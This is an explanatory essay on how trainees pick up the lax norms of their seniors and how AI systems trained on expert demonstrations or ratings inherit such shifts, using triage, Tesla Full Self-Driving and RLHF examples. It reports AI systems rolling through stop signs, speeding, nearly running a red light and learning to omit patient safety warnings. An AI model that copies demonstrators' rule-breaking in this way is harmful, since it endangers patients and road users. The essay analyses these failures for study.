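Medical educators use the term "hidden curriculum" for what students learn that no course sets out to teach. Frederic Hafferty and Ronald Franks argued in *The Hidden Curriculum, Ethics Teaching, and the Structure of Medical Education* (1994) that ethics lectures shape students' values much less than the everyday culture of a teaching hospital does. Students notice which patients the senior doctors joke about, which mistakes get discussed and which questions annoy the consultant. They also notice what earns rewards, since a school may teach that every patient deserves time but give its best marks to the student who gets through the most patients.

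A hidden curriculum can also teach good things, such as how to stay calm or break bad news kindly. It matters here because when formal teaching conflicts with daily practice, the people who grade a student usually represent daily practice.

#### Consent under anaesthesia

Medical students have long learned to perform pelvic examinations by practising on women under anaesthetic for an operation, sometimes without the women's permission. Ubel, Jepson and Silver-Isenstadt (2003), in *Don't Ask, Don't Tell*, surveyed 401 students at medical schools in the Philadelphia area. Students who had completed a rotation in obstetrics and gynaecology thought it less important to get a woman's consent than students who had not.

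The hidden curriculum would produce this pattern. A student who has seen respected surgeons skip asking for consent, and has gone along with it, has a motive to decide that asking doesn't matter much. But Ubel and colleagues compared different students at a single point in time, so they did not observe any student changing their mind. Some students may also have given consent less weight because they learned during the placement that the examination is brief and medically routine.

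In later surveys, students strongly support asking for consent, including those who have done their placements. The practice has been slower to change. Lori Bruce surveyed 101 students at seven American schools for *A Pot Ignored Boils On* (2020). Of the 92% who had examined a woman under anaesthetic, 61% had done so without her explicit consent. These students had adopted their seniors' conduct, but if they resembled the students in the other surveys, most did not share their seniors' opinion. An observer who recorded only what the students did would have missed this disagreement.

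#### Why juniors go along

Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis (1994), in *Do Clinical Clerks Suffer Ethical Erosion?*, asked students on hospital placements from six medical schools in Pennsylvania about their own conduct. The 665 who replied were 36% of those approached, and students troubled by their experiences may have been more likely to answer. More than half of the respondents said they had done something they believed was unethical, and 62% believed they had lost at least some of their ethical principles.

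Students who had seen a team member behave unethically were more likely to say that they had acted improperly themselves, either for fear of a poor evaluation or to fit in with the team. The link was stronger for fitting in. Students who had acted improperly for either reason were also about twice as likely to report that their principles had eroded. The misconduct may have worn down their principles, but the survey can't rule out that students with weaker principles were more willing to act improperly to please the team.

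Maben, Latter and Macleod Clark (2006), in *The Theory-Practice Gap*, followed newly qualified nurses in Britain, interviewing 26 of them twice over roughly their first year of work. The nurses had left college with strong ideals about patient care. On the wards they found unwritten rules, among them that physical care should be quick, that nurses should not get too involved with patients, and that newcomers should fit in and not cause trouble. Short staffing reinforced these rules as much as senior nurses did. When a nurse sat down to talk with a frightened patient, her colleagues let her know that she had left them more work.

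Junior doctors describe something similar about prescribing antibiotics. Charani, Castro-Sanchez and colleagues (2013) interviewed 39 staff at London hospitals for *Understanding the Determinants of Antimicrobial Prescribing Within Hospitals*. The hospitals had written policies on which drugs to use, but senior doctors felt free to depart from them based on their experience, and colleagues were reluctant to interfere. Juniors knew the policy but prescribed what their senior wanted, and they often had to learn a different set of exceptions when they changed teams.

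In both sets of interviews, juniors adopt the habits of the people around them without necessarily coming to agree with them. This makes their later behavior harder to predict, because a junior who only complied may drop a habit after leaving the team, while one who came to believe in it will teach it to the next junior.

#### The dispute over empathy

Many medical educators believe that students lose empathy during training, and they often blame cynical senior colleagues. The best-known evidence is *The Devil Is in the Third Year* (Hojat, Vergare and colleagues, 2009), which followed students at an American medical school. Their scores on an empathy questionnaire fell in the third year, when they began to spend most of their time with patients. *Empathy Decline and Its Reasons* (Neumann, Edelhäuser and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 18 studies of students and residents, most of which found a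 decline.

*Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Colliver, Conlee and colleagues, 2010) had already reviewed much of the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. The average drop in empathy was very small, and in several studies many students did not respond. Later reviews have found a mixture of falls, rises and no change.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure empathy. Nearly all of them ask students to rate their own attitudes, and a student who has met real patients may answer more modestly than one who hasn't. Results also depend on the questionnaire. In *The Complexity of Empathy During Medical School Training* (2017), Smith, Norman and Decety found that students' scores fell on the questionnaire Hojat had used but rose on another. Even a real fall in empathy would not show that senior colleagues caused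 it, because long hours and lack of sleep could have the same effect. The empathy studies are therefore weak support for the idea that trainees inherit hardened norms, although people often cite them for it.

### Which causes have a counterpart in machine training

People copy their seniors for reasons that only partly apply to an AI system. One is the wish to belong, which had the stronger link with misconduct in Feudtner's survey and may explain why advisers copied colleagues who resembled them. A system trained to predict what senior nurses did has no team to join. Training moves its predictions towards what the nurses recorded, whether or not it has anything in common with them.

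Fear of a bad evaluation has a closer counterpart in reinforcement learning, where raters who dislike needless alarms can discourage a model from raising them. But a student who keeps quiet for fear of a bad mark may privately keep a stricter standard and act on it once the placement ends, and developers can't assume that a model has done the same.

Trainees and AI systems are most alike in having few other examples to learn from. A recruit spends the first weeks on patrol with a single trainer, and a triage system may learn from the records of a single department. If every nurse in those records waits until 7, the system can't learn from them that 5 was possible. A language model has one advantage over the recruit, because its pre-training text probably included triage protocols and nursing textbooks. Its developers can also add records from other hospitals, which is easier than finding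 every recruit a second trainer for those first weeks.

A machine may also lack the reasons people have to resist a trainer's influence. The Dallas recruits had spent at least 36 weeks at the academy, had their own views about violence and would face the consequences of their decisions. These factors may help explain why they picked up only about a tenth of a trainer's deviation. Imitation learning rewards a system for matching its demonstrators as closely as possible, so the human figure does not indicate how much a machine could pick up.

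The order of lessons may matter in the opposite way for AI systems. Of the first three trainers in Dallas, only the first mattered. But neural networks tend to lose earlier lessons when later training conflicts with them, as Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). An AI system's last demonstrators may therefore deserve more scrutiny than its first.

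If Chen's doctors really did lose the spending habits of their residency, it was probably because they worked with people who had different ones. A triage system whose parameters stay fixed after deployment can't change this way. If its training records came from weeks when the nurses were angry or exhausted, it could keep using the threshold from those weeks long after the nurses had recovered.

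## Training on recorded expert behaviour

Behavioural cloning can pass on all of a demonstrator's deviation, whereas the Dallas recruits picked up only about a tenth of their trainers'.

### The cloning objective

Suppose the hospital has a file of *n* past triage decisions. Each entry pairs a situation *s* (the patient's score and notes) with the action *a* that the nurse took. Cloning adjusts the model until this sum is as large as possible:

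log p(a₁ | s₁) + log p(a₂ | s₂) + … + log p(aₙ | sₙ)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action *a* in situation *s*. The sum is larger when the model gives a higher probability to what the nurse did. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning of language models use the same objective, where the action is the next piece of text.

Say the senior nurses escalated 20 of 100 patients who scored 6, and nothing in the notes distinguishes those 20 from the rest. If the model escalates such patients with probability *p*, its average score per patient is:

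0.2 × ln p + 0.8 × ln(1 − p)

The average log-likelihood is highest at p = 0.2, where it equals −0.50. A model that escalated 90% of cases would score −1.86. One that always escalated, as the protocol requires, would score minus infinity, because it would have given zero probability to the seniors' decisions not to escalate 80 of the cases. Cloning therefore fits how often the seniors escalate, and the formula has no term for whether they should. With plenty of records and a flexible enough model, the learner's threshold matches the seniors', giving a pass-through of 1 before any baseline is subtracted.

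### What the records leave out

A complete triage file at least lists the patients who waited, so anyone can compare the nurses' decisions with the protocol, whereas a log of calls to the doctor would list only the patients the nurses escalated.

Most omissions are harder to see in a record than missing vital signs. In the Basel study, Grossmann's experts could tell that nurses had skipped these measurements because the values were absent. A warning that nobody gave usually leaves no such gap, since a nurse who sends someone home without telling him to come back if the pain spreads writes the same note as a nurse whose patient needed no warning.

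A language model will learn to omit the warning anyway. Each time a nurse's written advice ends without it, training makes the model a little more likely to leave it out too. Checking every note before training wouldn't catch the problem, because there is no sentence to delete. The reviewer would need a list of the cases in which a warning was due, and couldn't get one from the notes.

### Independent errors and shared shifts

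Copying experts can also improve on them. Suppose five nurses each judge patients correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one nurse's error makes another's no more likely. If they vote, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The group of nurses is right 94% of the time, although none of its members is right more than 80% of the time. With 25 such nurses, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

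A cloned model can reproduce the result of such a vote without anyone organising one. It has learned how often its demonstrators chose each action in similar situations, so if it always takes the likeliest action, it does what most of them would have done. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the model samples actions according to their learned probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest action, and at 0 the model always takes it.

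Now suppose the five nurses share a shortcut, and each lets patients with a 6 wait in 80% of cases. A model that samples will also let them wait in 80% of cases, and a model that always takes the most likely action will do so every time. The vote removes independent mistakes because they are in the minority. The exceptions to a shared habit are also in the minority, so the vote removes them too.

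With two possible actions, a temperature of T changes a learned probability q into:

q^(1/T) ÷ [q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)]

| How often the demonstrators take the shortcut | Model at temperature 1 | Model at temperature 0.5 | Model that always takes the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

If the protocol allows no shortcuts, the top row gives a pass-through of 1 when the model samples its actions and 1.25 when it always takes the likeliest one. Measuring thresholds would miss this difference, because the score at which the model escalates half the time does not change. When the model always takes the likeliest action, it no longer escalates the one in five patients with a score of 6 whom the seniors used to escalate.

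The bottom row is more encouraging, because a low temperature removes shortcuts that only a minority takes. The hospital could therefore try adding records from junior nurses who always escalate a 6. Once the juniors' patients make up more than 37.5% of the 6s in the file, escalation becomes the likelier action, and a model that always takes the likeliest action will follow the protocol. Just below that share, it would never escalate a 6. This remedy only works if the model can't infer from the record whether the patient's nurse was senior or junior. If seniors work nights and juniors work days, the model can learn both standards and apply the laxer one at night.

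### When a model outperforms its experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model trained only to imitate can outperform every expert in its data. They analysed an idealised case with *k* experts, each equally likely to have handled any given example. Every possible situation can occur in training, the data are unlimited, and the model can represent any pattern in them. Training on the cloning objective then produces exactly the average of the experts:

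model(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] ÷ k

where f₁(y | x) is the probability that the first expert gives answer *y* to question *x*. A model that samples from this average earns the experts' average score, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low enough temperature it can, but only if always taking the likeliest answer would beat the best expert.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this condition holds in two situations. In the first, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random. In the second, several experts each answer perfectly within their own specialty and at random outside it, and the test covers at least two specialties. The errors in both situations are spread evenly over the possible answers, so no wrong answer becomes the most likely one. Errors by nurses who share a hardened norm aren't spread evenly, because the nurses all tend towards the same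 wrong answer.

A model can still outperform its experts overall when they share a shift, because the condition concerns average performance. A triage model could be more accurate than every nurse by avoiding their scattered mistakes about chest pain and head injuries, and still leave every patient with a 6 in the waiting room. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would correctly conclude that the model was better than its nurses, but might never check how it handled patients with a 6.

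Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on public games between people rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw only the moves and result of each game, not the rules. At a temperature near zero, the models with the 1000 and 1300 limits played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their data. Much of the gain came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if the main benefit was avoiding occasional blunders.

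The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one by more than random mistakes. They found that players' moves in common positions, mostly openings and endgames, varied less in the data with the higher rating limit. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the datasets also differed in skill. In a separate simulation, they varied the disagreement between five artificial experts directly, and the model beat the best expert when disagreement was high and the temperature was low.

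If the explanation is right, the vote may do little for a model trained to imitate a profession. Companies look for demonstrators with long experience and similar training, and such people may have few random errors left to remove. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors "skill denoising" and describes two other ways to outperform experts, skill selection and skill generalization. Its simulated experts each had different knowledge, and several kinds of diversity in the data helped the model surpass them, but demonstrators who have all shifted in the same way lack diversity in that respect.

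### Rolling through stop signs

Driving is a useful real-world example because most drivers break the same rule. American drivers must stop completely at stop signs, and very few do. Tesla's cars have also rolled through stop signs, though the best-known instance was not caused by imitation.

#### The programmed version

In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function to customers testing Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, which a person must supervise despite its name. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the function as a deliberate design. If the driver had switched it on, the car could pass through an all-way stop without halting when it was moving slower than 5.6 mph, visibility was good, it detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby, and every road into the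 junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the function that let its cars roll through stop signs. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no collisions that the function had caused. Engineers may well have got the idea from the way people drive, but they wrote the conditions for a rolling stop themselves, so no network had to learn the habit from recordings. The recall therefore isn't evidence about behavioural cloning.

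Fortune (2023) reported a larger recall, of 362,758 vehicles, the following February. The regulator again mentioned cars that did not come to a complete stop. This recall also came before Tesla introduced the version it trained on human driving.

#### The learned version

Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software replaced most of the hand-written driving code with a neural network trained on video of people driving. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated it in a livestream in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that the car slowed at one stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that the software had no line of code for stopping at them, and that Tesla had artificially trained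 it to do so because regulators insisted.

One would expect this from the cloning objective. If 0.5% of the training clips show a full stop, a model that samples its actions will stop fully once in 200 times, and a model that always takes the most likely action never will. The obvious correction is to train on a much higher share of full stops than occurs on the road, although Kothari doesn't specify Tesla's method. For full stops to make up half of the training examples, each one would have to count 199 times.

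Tesla could correct the behaviour because a law defined what was right and a regulator enforced it. A hospital whose nurses have stopped giving a warning may have no such law or regulator, and it can't rebalance its records to fix an omission that nobody has noticed.

The evidence for inheritance is still thin. It consists of one stop sign in one livestream and a figure that Tesla calculated from its own data. It includes no comparison with a network trained on drivers who do stop. Tesla's older software also sometimes failed to stop completely, so some of the behaviour might have appeared without human demonstrations.

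Imitation also can't explain every violation. Later in the same drive, the car nearly ran a red light, and Musk had to intervene. Most drivers stop at red lights, so a system that copied them accurately would too. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for information about cases in which the software's response to signals, signs or lane markings may have broken traffic law. Reuters (2026) reported that one federal investigation involves dozens of cases of cars running red lights or turning into oncoming traffic. These look like failures to drive as people do, because an inherited norm should appear only where the demonstrators themselves break the rule.

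It's also debatable whether a rolling stop is a hardened norm. A driver who can see that a junction is empty may be judging the risk accurately, and Tesla tried to specify when a slow roll is safe through the conditions it programmed in 2020. Teslarati, a news site that covers the company, reported in September 2023 that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human habits that don't strictly follow the rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

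#### Choosing better demonstrators

Tesla copied good driving rather than the driving of its average customer. In a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted by Greenspun (2023), Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff explains that the company only used clips of people handling a situation well. Employees graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

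Filtering out poorly rated drivers should remove reckless driving. But a passenger may give five stars to a driver who rolls through an empty junction, and if nearly everyone does this, so do nearly all the good drivers. Filtering removes a shift in behaviour that most experts share only if the graders notice it and mark it down. Using ratings in place of actions has the same weakness.

Tesla has also hired better demonstrators for Europe. *Article 39*, its safety case for European regulators, describes about 2 million miles of "Golden Manual" driving, in which trained operators drove by hand to produce training data. Even so, stop signs had the second-lowest pass rate among 24 kinds of situation tested on fixed routes in six European cities. The cars passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%.

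A test counted as a failure when the safety driver took over. Tesla does not break the failures down by cause, so some cars may have rolled and others may have missed the sign or done something else wrong. The figure also depends on the safety drivers' standards. Tesla's test description calls for a complete stop, but a driver who saw nothing wrong with a slow roll might have let it pass.

#### Keeping up with traffic

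Speeding is harder to judge because Tesla has openly argued for some of it. Tesla asked European regulators to let the car exceed the detected speed limit when that suits the surrounding traffic. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, says the car can adapt its speed to other vehicles when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate, and that this departs from current legislation. *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (heise online, April 2026) reported that the Netherlands had become the first European country to approve the supervised system for general use.

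To support its request, Tesla examined 680 moments when a car in Europe was exceeding the detected limit. In 98% of them, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. This is decent evidence that the software doesn't drive more recklessly than nearby drivers. But the comparison can't detect a shift that the car shares with the surrounding traffic, because that traffic is the reference standard. If everyone on a road drives 15 km/h over the limit, a car that does the same will show no difference. Matching the traffic may still be sensible, since detected limits are sometimes wrong and driving much slower than other vehicles is also dangerous.

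American accounts are less reassuring. Five former employees who had labelled videos for Tesla told Reuters that clips regularly showed the software speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low priority. One said they had seen a car do 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos. Another employee linked speeding of 20 to 30 mph over the limit to a mode called "Mad Max", which Tesla had introduced for more aggressive driving. Here too, the speeding may have come from a company's decision rather than from anything the network learned from drivers.

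### Inferring goals from behaviour

Elluswamy wrote, in a post reported by Teslarati, that when companies train on human data, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value". But people who roll through a stop sign don't necessarily value rolling stops. They may want to save three seconds, or may not have noticed that the car was still moving. A system that learned what drivers want as well as what they do might drive better than them.

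Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to build such a system. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which rates each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that maximises reward. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A system can then pursue that reward with its own abilities, including in situations the demonstrators never faced.

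The search needs some assumption about how people turn their goals into actions. A common one is that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. On this assumption, seniors who let 80% of their patients with a 6 wait must value waiting more:

value of waiting − value of escalating = ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.39

The method treats the other 20% of decisions as random errors. If the seniors have hardened, those were the good decisions and the rest were the mistakes. A system that maximised the inferred reward would let every patient with a 6 wait.

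A better assumption might fix this, but the behaviour itself can't tell us which assumption is better. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and blind spots, and turns the reward into behaviour, π:

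p(R) = π

An observer sees only the expert's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Their one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly. A senior nurse, for example, could want nothing and act by rote, be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, or want the reverse and always pick the worst way to get it. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

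Nobody would take the third explanation seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out such explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. All three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, because a program can construct them from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a nurse who wants her patients to live from one who wants them dead and is bad at achieving it.

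Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last part, but do not prove it. They say the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and when it operates. An explanation's length also depends on the programming language used, so the result holds only for languages that are reasonable in a sense they can't fully define. But even if a sensible explanation were the shortest, its mirror image would be about as short.

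The hospital's problem is more ordinary, because its calibrated nurses and its hardened ones may want the same thing for their patients and differ only in how well they estimate the risk.

### Assumptions that narrow the gap

These results apply to an observer who has only behaviour to go on and assumes nothing beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and lapses all the time and often agree, so we must share further assumptions that we did not get from observation. They hope that a few modest assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

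One approach is to assume that people have a particular bias and estimate its strength together with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that did this for short-sighted planning. A similar method might work for hardened norms. If uneventful shifts reassure nurses too much, their thresholds should rise gradually during a run of quiet shifts and drop after a bad case, whereas the threshold of a well-calibrated nurse who has seen thousands of patients should hardly change. But this method would miss a nurse whose threshold rose years ago and has stayed the same since.

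Outcomes are more informative. Suppose the hospital assumes that its nurses want to prevent harm, that a prompt call to the doctor prevents it, and that a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless call. Nurses should then escalate whenever the risk of an emergency exceeds:

1 ÷ (1 + 50) ≈ 2%

If 1% of patients who score 6 get dangerously worse, the seniors are right to let them wait, but if 5% do, the seniors have hardened. This judgment depends on treating a missed emergency as 50 times as bad as a needless call, a ratio that can't be learned by watching nurses. If a missed emergency is 200 times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 0.5%, and seniors who accept a 1% risk are too relaxed. But doctors and patients can argue about the ratio openly, which they can't do with a threshold hidden in a trained model.

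The hospital would also have to be careful about whose outcomes it counted. The seniors probably did not choose at random which fifth of the patients scoring 6 to escalate. They may have picked those who looked worst, for reasons not recorded in the notes. The patients who waited would then be healthier, and the hospital would underestimate the danger of making every patient with a 6 wait if it looked only at their outcomes. A model that always takes the most likely action would make all of them wait.

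## Training on expert ratings

A hospital that doesn't trust its triage records could instead ask nurses to rate a model's answers and train it on those ratings. A nurse with no time to write a careful message to every patient can still recognise one, and she can judge answers that no nurse has ever given. But she probably rates with the same threshold she uses in the waiting room. How much of that threshold the model learns depends on what the hospital asks her and how training uses her reply.

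### From a comparison to a score

A rater might face the same choice between two replies to a patient who would score 6. Answer A is warm and detailed and advises him to wait until morning. Answer B is curt and tells him to come in now. The instructions may ask the rater only which answer is better.

Most reward models turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and works much like chess ratings. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

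P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one 3 points ahead wins 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Only the difference between the scores matters. If a lenient nurse gives every answer 2 points more than her colleagues do, both scores rise by 2 and her choices stay the same. Comparisons therefore remove this kind of leniency, which would distort marks out of five.

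They don't remove the leniency of a nurse who gives harm less weight. Suppose raters judge answers like this:

score = quality − w × harm

Here *w* is the weight they put on harm. Answer A has a quality of 4, and a harm of 2 because waiting is risky. Answer B has a quality of 3 and a harm of 0.

| Weight on harm (w) | Score of A | Score of B | How often raters prefer A | How often raters prefer B |
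|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 3 | 60% | 40% |

Suppose the reference standard is a weight of 1 and the raters' weight is 0.3. A reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly also has a weight of 0.3, so its pass-through is 1.

We can't tell from the choices why the raters mind A so little. A nurse who thinks waiting does 2 points of harm but gives harm a weight of 0.3 takes 0.6 points off A. So does a nurse who gives harm its full weight but thinks waiting does only 0.6 points of harm. The reward model gets the same data from both, so comparisons are no better than triage records for telling calibration from a hardened norm.

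A rater's strictness can also cancel out. If neither answer tells the patient which symptoms should bring him back, a rater who objects to the omission marks both down equally, so her objection doesn't affect which one she chooses. Raters can teach a model to give this warning only if some of the answers they compare include it.

### From the score to the trained model

During the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty keeps the language model close to the model it started as, since otherwise it can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. If this training reached its theoretical best, the odds of the model giving A and not B would be:

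odds after training = odds before training × e^((score of A − score of B) ÷ λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model was equally likely to give either answer and λ is 0.1. The raters with a weight of 0.3 put A ahead by 0.4 points, and the trained model gives A 98% of the time. A mild preference among the raters has become a near-certainty, much as a low temperature turns a common shortcut into a universal one.

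In a mixed group, A comes out ahead once about 70% of the raters have a weight of 0.3. Raters with that weight need more than a bare majority because the stricter raters choose more consistently.

Real training may fall well short of this. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, traced human priorities through both steps. They used two public datasets of people's choices between pairs of answers, and 21 principles such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. They noted which principle the human choice agreed with when two principles favoured different answers, and ranked the principles from many such cases. They then ranked the principles for reward models trained on the same choices, and for language models trained with those reward models.

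Buyl and colleagues compared rankings of principles by counting the pairs that appeared in the opposite order. Unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs. The reward models they trained differed from the human raters on 14% to 21% of pairs, so the models had learned most of the raters' priorities. The language models differed on 44% to 71%, and were no closer to the raters after reinforcement learning than before.

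The experiment by Buyl and colleagues is good evidence that reward models pick up human priorities, but much weaker evidence that the finished language models don't. The researchers tested the language models by asking them which of two answers was better, whereas reinforcement learning had trained them to write answers. A model could learn to write more cautiously and still choose the reckless answer when asked to judge. The two models they trained were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

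### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Specialists might give a reward model a clearer signal than other raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of any potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes practising on other examples and discussing where they differed.

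The raters still agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured the reliability of the ratings with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. Values under 0.40 conventionally count as poor, and those for the eight qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

This statistic also falls when the answers are very similar, which could explain some of the result but not the difference between the psychiatrists' averages. One psychiatrist averaged 3.82 and another 2.13 on a five-point scale for whether an answer made the limits of an AI clear.

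Some of the widest disagreement was about suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists' ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and by 0.57 on self-harm. They agreed most about attention-deficit disorder, where the average deviation was 0.46. These differences are not large, but they go against the hope that experts will converge when lives are at stake.

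Jafari and colleagues then interviewed the psychiatrists and found three outlooks. One psychiatrist first asked "could this hurt someone?" about every answer and generally passed those that couldn't. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never try again. The third stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another, and that a chatbot has almost no information about the person it is answering.

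These outlooks explain the 1.69-point gap. The psychiatrist who stressed culture gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. Few did, so this psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. The psychiatrist who put safety first was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. This psychiatrist gave a 4 to 170 answers, and the colleague who stressed culture gave 163 of those a 2.

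Experts' outlooks affect the labels, and a company that hired only one of these psychiatrists would train a noticeably different model than if it had hired another. Jafari and colleagues add that averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings produces a standard that none of them holds. With only three raters, all trained in the United States, the study can't show how common each outlook is.

It also doesn't show that any of the three had hardened. Showing that would require a reference standard, such as what happened to people who received the answers, but the messages were invented, so there were no outcomes to check. The generous psychiatrist may have stopped noticing a danger, or may have learned that a fussy disclaimer drives patients away. The paper also describes its harm scale inconsistently, once with 5 as the best score and once with high scores meaning more harm, so it's unclear which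 of the three took harm most seriously.

The psychiatrists scored answers individually, whereas a reward model usually learns from comparisons. If Jafari and colleagues had asked which of two answers was clearer about the limits of AI, the psychiatrist who gave nearly every answer a 2 would have had little basis for choosing. The demand for an explicit reminder, the strictest standard in the study, would have been mostly absent from the data.

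When experts disagree, a developer can at least see that something is contested. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a signal that a topic needs more cautious behaviour or human review. If all three psychiatrists shared a hardened norm, it would bring their ratings closer together, and the developer would get no such signal.

### What raters are asked

A developer can get a different norm by changing the question, even if the raters stay the same. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, which for the dress code included short skirts and high skin exposure.

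Some participants answered only factual questions, such as whether an outfit exposed a lot of skin. The researchers applied the rule themselves, counting a violation if any prohibited feature was present. Other participants read the rule and decided whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and twenty people labelled each item under each condition.

Logically the two methods should give the same answer, but the factual questions produced more violations in all four settings. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what the labels were for did not close the gap. People judging a violation were also less likely to report that a feature was there.

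The models inherited the difference. Those trained on the factual labels condemned more items than people did when asked directly whether an item broke the rule. The loss of accuracy was as large as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels would cause.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a wrong judgement could hurt someone. Their participants were online workers with no special training, so their leniency did not come from years on the job. If a hospital asks nurses to record symptoms, applies the protocol by computer, and finds the result stricter than the nurses' own decisions, some of that gap could appear even among people who had never worked in triage. The gap might also run the other way in triage, because giving a patient the benefit of the doubt could mean calling the doctor.

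The choice of label can matter more when it changes whose experience counts. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the scale may miss something in the knee.

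A group of American researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays, using each patient's own report of pain as the label. They then tested it on new patients. Among these, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of that gap, and the network's predictions from the X-rays accounted for 43%. So the images contained signs of pain that the experts' scale left out.

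Learning to reproduce the grades would not have taught a network to find those signs. Adding more radiologists wouldn't have helped, because they would all have used the same scale. The effect is like that of a shared shift, but this isn't a hardened norm, because the standard was too narrow from the start and had not loosened.

Patients' reports are an imperfect standard. The network trained on them explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades, and the researchers couldn't identify which features it used. The results also depended on which patients supplied the labels. When the training data included Black patients, the network accounted for 4.9 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did. With training sets of the same size that excluded Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much.

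### When experts and the public differ

If patients and radiologists can give such different labels, a developer has to decide whose to use. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the choice depends on the raters' role, which developers rarely make explicit, and distinguishes three possible roles.

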